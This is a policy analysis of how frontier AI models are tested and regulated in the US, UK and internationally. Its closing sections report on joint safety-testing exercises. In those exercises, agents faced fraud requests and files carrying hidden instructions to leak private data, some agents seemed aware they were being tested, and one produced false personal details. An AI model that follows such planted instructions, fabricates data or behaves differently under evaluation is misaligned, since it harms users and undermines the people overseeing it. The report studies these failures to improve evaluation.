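### Informal pressure and unpublished standards

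The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios reporting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies had not seen the details of the final version before a briefing on August 4. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review or even say that it took place.

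Critics with very different politics describe the arrangement in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Londoño, at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a "licensing system in disguise", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says it is voluntary in name only.

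Their main evidence is what happened in June. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI called this the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but was not restricted. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government had a good reason to treat the two companies differently.

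The president's order disclaims any licensing power. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The developers objected to mandatory testing in an earlier draft of the order, and the president signed a voluntary version instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive".

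The legal point is sound, but it doesn't answer the complaint. If a company follows a request because it wants to avoid trouble, there is no order for a court to annul. The best evidence that the process is voluntary would be a developer that refused a request, released its model and suffered no consequences, but no such case seems to be public. Altman's praise is weak evidence, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to criticise it.

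The administration says it will share its criteria and methods only with developers and researchers who need them, according to tportal. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass published questions, and attackers might learn which abilities the government worried about. These risks don't justify hiding the whole framework, because the government could publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can contest the result without revealing the questions.

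The testing could also outlast the voluntary policy. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is the "scaffolding" that a mandatory system would need. If Congress later gave someone the power to stop a release, the agencies would already be able to identify the models that needed attention.

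### Who could stop a release

The proposals before Congress and the administration differ most in who could stop a release, and when:

| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself |
| American AI Security Act | The government | The NSA in effect, until the deadline passes |
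| CAISI as gatekeeper | CAISI | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| Industry-funded standards body | The new body | Nobody at first; the body in effect if review becomes compulsory |

The American AI Security Act sets a review deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, which protects developers from an endless review. But an evaluator with CAISI's present budget might often miss the deadline, and the developer could then release the model.

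Sexton proposes that CAISI, which tests AI models, also have the final say on whether each one is safe enough to release. He wants every refusal to be time-limited and reversible where possible. He concedes that agencies can be much slower than AI developers, and that a White House could use CAISI's power for reasons unrelated to safety. Such misuse is a serious risk because CAISI is part of a department whose head the president can fire. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring CAISI to publish its reasons and by allowing appeals, but the president would still choose the people in charge.

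Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed using private auditors instead. They released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The government would license "independent verification organizations", which developers would pay to check their safety claims and procedures. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Duties vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

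Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But no one has to clear a model before release, so the developer can release it unless a verifier reports such a risk and the Secretary acts on the report. Sexton criticises both bills for not requiring anyone to consider, before release, whether to block a model.

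This arrangement separates the people who know the model best from the person who can stop it, much as EU medicines law does. The incentives are worse, though, because a verifier that often raised alarms might lose its customers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares a similar funding problem to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. If a government body assigned verifiers to developers, the verifiers would have less reason to please them.

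Nguyen and colleagues were writing about another plan, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. It would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved effective, review would become a condition of deployment in the United States. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal along these lines.

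Nguyen and colleagues accept the general form but want public bodies and nonprofits to do the testing, and neutral funders to pay for writing the standards. They also want developers to commit to several years of funding and model access together, so that developers can't quietly withdraw either. At present each developer decides whether to grant access for each release, so an evaluator has reason to worry that it will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

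None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The American AI Security Act is less than a month old, no bill that has advanced would make CAISI a gatekeeper, and all pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would widen incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

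A US law that gave anyone a strong power to stop AI releases would need support from Republicans, and probably from the president. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

### State laws and preemption

States have moved faster than Congress. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by ARI, an advocacy group that supports stronger rules, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets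 a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

These duties are binding, but they don't amount to a veto. ARI says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. A developer with a weak safety plan can comply with a disclosure law by describing the plan honestly and following it.

States therefore have legal powers over developers, while the federal government has most of the testing expertise. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent and the developer released it anyway, CAISI could do nothing more. California could fine the developer for breaking its published plan or hiding an incident, but not just because CAISI thought the model was dangerous. California might not know about the finding, since nobody has to publish it.

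Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could leave even fewer binding duties. The Great American AI Act draft would freeze certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act has no such time limit in its title or summary, but it covers a narrower range of subjects. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those subjects include most of what California's law covers. States could still protect minors, set rules for organisations that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy.

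On November 19 Trahan released an outline that replaces this with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. States and developers could disagree about which law is more protective. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours, sooner than the federal law does, but cover fewer kinds of incident. Courts would have to decide such cases unless Congress wrote a rule for them.

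Supporters of a single national standard argue that developers shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in December that inconsistent rules would particularly hurt small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is weaker for frontier AI laws than for AI laws in general, because the frontier laws put their main duties on a handful of very large companies. The association estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

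ARI would allow federal law to preempt state law only if the government first set and enforced mandatory standards, required developers' models to pass transparent testing before release, and had a clear procedure for stopping a dangerous model. Even then, ARI argues that federal law should displace only state rules on the exact function it had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and that following the federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits under other state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

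The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on the question.

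A White House letter may have been enough to stop a bill on frontier AI in Utah. In February, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. He told the December panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep subjects such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online. This division would suit frontier models fairly well, but only once a federal body had power over catastrophic risks.

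### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has one national testing institute, AISI, and no equivalent dispute with its regions. AISI is much better funded than CAISI, with about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site reporter.gr. It can hire more testers and run more demanding tests, but it needs developers' consent to see unreleased models and cannot fine a company that refuses.

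Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules in its 2024 election manifesto for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Almost two years later, AISI's testing was still voluntary, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

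A statutory right to test would help with a developer that wanted to sell in Britain but not to cooperate. Parliament could make access for testing a condition of offering the model there, so AISI would no longer have to worry that criticism would lose it access to the next model. The right would help less if a developer launched only in the United States, because Britain would have no market access to withhold. AISI faced this problem in September 2026.

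### The American request to withhold models from AISI

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and gave access only to a group of American organisations. AISI could not test the model before release, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that the exclusion was a sign of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

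Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

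A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure US systems before the developers shared the models with partners. The official said the developers were American companies and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr. However, Anthropic had said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

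The British government downplayed the matter. It said AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, had already told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI still tested some of the most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra.

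The Astra test suggests that the American policy concerned the order of testing and was not a complete ban. OpenAI had submitted Astra for American review, and AISI also tested it before the public release. The American reason for the policy also has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each extra organisation with early access makes a leak more likely, and a few weeks' notice lets the US government repair its own systems first.

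Britain, however, gets that notice later or not at all, and a developer that launches soon after the American review may leave AISI no time to test the model. The world then loses a second test. If two evaluators would each independently find a given flaw 60% of the time, together they would find it 84% of the time. AISI had no legal means to object, because nobody had broken an agreement it could enforce. The request was not legally binding on the companies either, but they had seen in June what the administration could do to a model it disliked.

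*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said on October 13 that outsiders still could not tell whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. British ministers therefore could not know whether they faced a one-off request or a standing rule. Altman had said in September that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important, but he did not promise AISI access to any particular model.

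On December 3, administration officials met the six companies that had signed September's voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones listed in the article concerns access for foreign governments, so an auditor paid by a developer may see the developer's next model before AISI does.

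## Proposals for an international evaluator of frontier AI

Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed several international evaluators of frontier AI. Such a body could have a treaty right to test models. No treaty gave Britain that right when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. The proposals differ in what the body would assess, whom its findings would bind, what would happen after a breach and who could overrule it. None of them clearly takes the decision to release a model away from national governments.

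### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would assess whether countries' laws and regulations met international standards for civilian AI, and certify the countries that passed. Its findings would not bind developers. Participating countries would enforce them by refusing imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps by withholding AI chips from those countries. A country that failed could keep its rules and accept the loss of trade. Each participant would also control its own borders, so it could in effect overrule the organisation by continuing to trade with uncertified countries.

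In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares the plan to ICAO, the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries more cautiously. The United Arab Emirates spent two years on the list and had to tighten its enforcement before it came off in February 2024.

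*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggests similar import limits and compares them to bans on flights from countries without ICAO certification. In practice, ICAO audits countries, and individual states impose the restrictions. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. This put pressure on Mexico because its airlines needed the American market. Importing countries would find it much harder to put similar pressure on the United States over AI, because they would lose access to many of the best models.

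An international evaluator still has good reasons to assess countries instead of models. It would have fewer assessments to do. For example, reviewing ten countries every two years would take five reviews a year, while testing 20 models with four major versions a year each would take 80 tests, most of them urgent. Laws also change more slowly than models, so findings stay useful for longer. Reviewers can read statutes and interview regulators without seeing a developer's weights, which should make governments more willing to join. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. National governments would also keep the decision on each release, so voters could still hold someone responsible for it.

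### Separate jobs for separate bodies

Ho and colleagues identify eight functions that international institutions could perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They group these functions into four possible institutions.

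One proposed institution, a Commission on Frontier AI, would assess the scientific evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Its findings would be advisory, and governments could ignore them without penalty. Another, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, through anything from countries' reports on themselves to inspections of large data centres. Other states, rather than the organization, would decide whether to penalise a country that fell short, for example by cutting off its access to AI technology or computing power, or by closing their markets to its AI. The other two proposed institutions would share AI and do safety research, so they would not need to judge compliance.

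According to the paper, harmonising regulation requires only common standards and help with applying them, whereas managing rivalry between states requires monitoring and control of inputs. Governments that fear their rivals will cheat therefore need a much stronger international body than governments that only want similar rules. Either kind of body would struggle to keep its standards current, because international standard-setting tends to be slow and a frontier model can be out of date within a year.

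### Inspectors and chips

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. In time it might send inspectors to the largest data centres to check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. National regulators would still decide whether a company could train or release a model.

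Under a second agreement, countries that help produce advanced AI chips would penalize a breach by no longer exporting large quantities of these chips to any country not found compliant with the agency's standards. Such a country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because chips go out of date quickly. It would also struggle to find another supplier, since a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control many of the steps in production. The participating states could reassess the country if it later complied. They would therefore make the final decision, and the agency would mainly supply the findings.

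Belfield agrees with critics that a finished AI model, unlike uranium, is intangible software, but points out that training one takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues that computing power is a more promising target for verification than many properties of frontier models, which even their developers find hard to verify. But an inspector who confirms that a data centre ran only the training its owner had reported still won't know whether the new model can help someone make a nerve agent. The scheme is therefore better at catching secret training than at settling a dispute about a known model. Belfield accepts that it would also become much less effective if developers learned to build frontier models with far less computing power.

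The IAEA has less power over individual projects than the comparison may suggest. National regulators, rather than the IAEA, license nuclear power stations. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the Board reports the country to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most frontier developers. An AI agency that relied on the Council could hardly act against either. Belfield's chip agreement avoids the Council, but it would depend on American participation, so it could not easily penalise the United States. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

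### Testing as the price of market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made a different proposal in a Project Syndicate commentary in October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. The governments could share testing facilities, but PYMNTS mentions no body that would rule on a disputed result, so each government would presumably decide for itself.

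Countries' threat to close their markets to untested models would be much stronger if they acted together. Suppose a developer earns 3 units in each of ten countries and 70 elsewhere, and a test would cost it 5. If only one country demands the test, the developer will do better by leaving that market. If all ten demand it, leaving would cost 30, so the developer takes the test. But if the model fails, the developer can still release it elsewhere and earn 70. A group of countries can therefore secure a test more easily than it can stop a dangerous release.

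| Proposal | What it assesses | Whom its findings bind | What follows from a breach | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organisation | Countries' laws and regulators | Nobody directly | Loss of trade, perhaps of chips | Each trading partner, by continuing to trade |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Mainly countries' rules and enforcement | Countries that accept its standards | Possible loss of AI access, computing power or markets | The states that would impose the penalty |
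| International AI Agency with a chip agreement | Companies, data centres and national rules | States in the chip agreement | No large purchases of advanced chips | The participating states |
| Joint market access | Developers and their models | Developers that want to sell there | Exclusion from the group's markets | Presumably each government |

### Two certified countries and one model

Regulators in two countries certified by the International AI Organisation could reach opposite decisions on the same model, with one clearing it and the other refusing. If both countries had the laws, staff and powers that the standards require, neither would have broken a rule and the organisation would have nothing to decide. Well-established aviation regulators disagreed in this way over the Boeing 737 MAX, which China cleared more than a year after the United States did.

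Certification could make bad decisions less common. In the earlier example of five regulators that each wrongly clear 5% of unsafe models, the chance that at least one clears a given unsafe model is 22.6%. If one of the five were much worse and wrongly cleared half of them, the chance would be 59%. A certifier that brought this regulator up to the others' level would more than halve the risk. But reducing the risk to 5% would require all five regulators to have error rates of about 1%. Reviewers could hardly tell a 1% error rate from a 5% one by reading laws and interviewing officials, and regulators would probably see too few unsafe models for their records to show the difference.

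The organisation could write stricter standards that required every certified country to use the same tests and numerical limits. Regulators would then disagree less often, but the organisation would be deciding how much risk each country accepted, and governments would lose much of the independence that makes certification attractive to them.

The certifier could also withdraw a country's certificate for recklessly clearing a single model. But that penalty would come after the model's release and affect all of the country's AI exports, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the model, so the certifier would probably reserve it for repeated failures.

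### How many countries could pass

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give a good idea of what a certifier would find. They studied 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, as of July 30, 2026. Sixteen of them have provisions on at least three of four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating AI, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law, and the share is much lower for evaluation:

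| Provisions on evaluation and verification | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 136 |
| In binding law | 6 |
| Binding, and requiring someone to evaluate | 4 |
| Binding on the company that built the model | 2 |

The last two are in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Framework Act, but the paper's abstract counts only the EU. The lower count seems fairer. Under the Korean article, companies should try to get certification before they offer high-impact AI, which is weaker than a duty to test.

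Most of the 136 provisions rely on self-assessment, and only 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party. The provisions usually specify a type of test but not what result would count as a failure. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but of these only the EU AI Office can act on its findings.

Suppose a certifier required each jurisdiction to legally oblige developers to test their models and to have an evaluator that could act on the results. The EU would pass, as would France and Germany, which the survey counts separately but which apply EU law. The other 17 jurisdictions would probably all fail. If the certifier also required official clearance of models before release, the EU would fail too. If it accepted much weaker rules, its certificate would provide little information about the models a country allowed to be released.

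The survey may understate some governments' influence, because it records what legal texts require and not what happens in practice. One Japanese interviewee said companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The survey also leaves out defence and national security rules and does not cover the United States or China. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require developers to evaluate their models, but none had passed when the survey closed.

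### What governments have asked for

The proposal supported by the most governments is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). President Alexander Stubb launched it with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on September 21. The Dutch government published it the next day with the support of leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

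*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a possible body that would verify compliance, but the call's text, as it appears in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), uses the more cautious phrase "enable verification". A body that verifies compliance must judge whether a country or company has kept its promises, whereas one that enables verification might only supply test methods or a laboratory. The body would also "convene states" when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, but no action beyond that meeting is certain.

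The signatories ask UN members only to explore creating such an institution. Their call is not binding and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). They also ask companies to introduce mandatory testing before release, although only governments can make testing mandatory. Some signatories' countries are far from doing this. South Africa's president signed, but Schwab and colleagues found no provisions on general-purpose AI in his country, which had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April.

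The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS.

On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together around another text. Libnanews (2026) reports that seven companies signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are supposed to cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory will include the non-sensitive results. The directory could give regulators some shared evidence, but the French announcement mentioned no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

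The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the same meeting and offered AISI's expertise. He wants to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and, according to Stanciuc, to broker a global agreement. The G20 has the advantage of including all six large countries missing from the original call. But it works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any text that went too far for them, and its declarations do not bind its members.

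The United States opposed a central body before these initiatives. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The American testing center's task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation is consistent with that view.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely base, and emphasised cooperation and wider access to AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, recommends starting with joint evaluations and gradually exploring mutual recognition of the results. The group does not speak for any government, so its report is only weak evidence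 of what Beijing would accept. The report also found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

### The UN process

The UN already has a body similar to the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues described. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose assessments inform governments but do not prescribe policy. The panel released its first thematic brief, on safety and the loss of human control, on the day Stubb and Støre launched their call. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

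The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on December 15, partly to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). Governments will also meet at an AI summit in Geneva that June, where LaForge and Orr want middle powers to present a joint safety agenda.

On September 26 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a treaty, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Framework conventions usually set out general duties and leave the details to later agreements, which can take years. The UN climate convention dates from 1992, for example, but binding emission limits came only with the Kyoto Protocol, which was adopted in 1997 and took effect in 2005. By November 23, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General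 Assembly to start negotiations on Singapore's proposal.

Balakrishnan pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University working paper, had recommended drawing on several institutions because none could simply be copied. It also warned that a few companies, mostly American, held most of the safety expertise and computing power, which limited what the UN could do alone.

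According to Biometric Update, a convention would still have to settle whether countries would recognise each other's evaluations, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to governments. Balakrishnan said the main obstacle was that countries did not trust each other. He suggested starting with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, which governments could agree on without first settling either question.

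## Whether divided authority can settle conflicting decisions on one model

Comparable testing methods, which Balakrishnan wants governments to agree on first, are only part of what a central evaluator would need to end inconsistent approvals. The claim that it could do so rests on five premises:

1. Evaluators' results are comparable, so a regulator can rely on a test that someone else ran.
2. The evaluator can test the version people will use, both before release and after updates.
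3. It finishes while its decision still matters.
4. Someone can enforce that decision.
5. States obey even when the decision overrules them.

Enforcement and obedience alone would make decisions consistent, even if a central body made them by tossing a coin. The other premises determine whether the decisions are good, and states won't obey bad decisions for long. The claim therefore needs all five premises. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding for a given model, the chance of all five holding would be only 33%.

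### Comparable results

The members of NAAIMES have tested models together three times, mainly to learn how much their methods affect the results. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams then compared code and output logs and found that their software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

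Scores on another test, SQuAD 2.0, differed because the teams had varied their prompts on purpose to see how much this mattered. The test measures reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. If a law had set a limit of 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

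The next exercise, in February 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more models with public weights, in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia took part along with institutes or government offices from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). An AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers found errors in its grading, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat the results as showing whether any system was unsafe or fit for release.

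The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two agents handled 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, and others required it to read a file containing hidden instructions to leak private data. On average, human graders judged one agent's behaviour safe in 46% of tasks and the other's in 23%.

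Two AI models graded the same runs and disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. In most languages they were more lenient than the humans. Suppose people pass an agent on 46% of tasks and an AI grader disagrees with them on 23%, always in the agent's favour. The agent's pass rate would be 69% under the AI grader, so a regulator with a 50% pass mark would refuse the agent if people graded it and clear it if the AI did.

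The human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and more testing would not settle that.

Three members (the EU AI Office, Britain and Australia) ran a separate set of cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two open models on 119 hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. Neither changing the prompts nor removing one of the agents' tools made a significant difference. Making the output more random worsened one model's results. The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models did far worse on one set of tasks than on the other. This is fairly good news for a central evaluator, because small differences in method may matter less once everyone uses the same tasks and software.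 But the agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members listed eight areas of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- state what each evaluation is for
- report their methods openly enough for others to repeat the work
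- match the model's settings to the purpose, such as finding its best performance or its typical one
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give uncertainty estimates and design tests that reflect real use
- consider different languages and cultures

NIST calls this consensus "preliminary". The members did not settle how much evaluators should share, or whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm. Canada's institute has since argued for general openness, except for sensitive material such as data sets on biological weapons and details of jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That exception is sensible, but a regulator without access to that material cannot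 repeat the tests most likely to cause a dispute.

The network's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, July 2026), makes the principles more precise. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but may prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do. The document does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves most of the detail on agents to other guides, although decisions on dangerous models will often depend on these kinds of tests.

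*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standard evaluations could support both voluntary and mandatory regimes and reduce companies' costs. The joint exercises suggest that standardisation is realistic for simple tests, provided evaluators share their code and agree on the purpose beforehand, but it is still some way off for tests of agents.

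### Testing the version people use

A model's name does not identify what was tested. NAAIMES warns that two companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save computing power. It tells evaluators to record the version, the provider, the settings and whether safeguards were on. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch a badly served model. This check is useful but makes evaluators more likely to miss whatever the developer missed.

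Some models also behave differently when they notice that they are being tested. In the English part of the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. One agent still generated false personal details, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. An evaluator can report such signs, but a model that shows none may still have noticed the test.

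Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much evaluation research has focused on models, while people experience the risks through applications built on them. The developer can change an application's filters or standing instructions overnight. Fable 5 came back with different safeguards less than three weeks after the American order.

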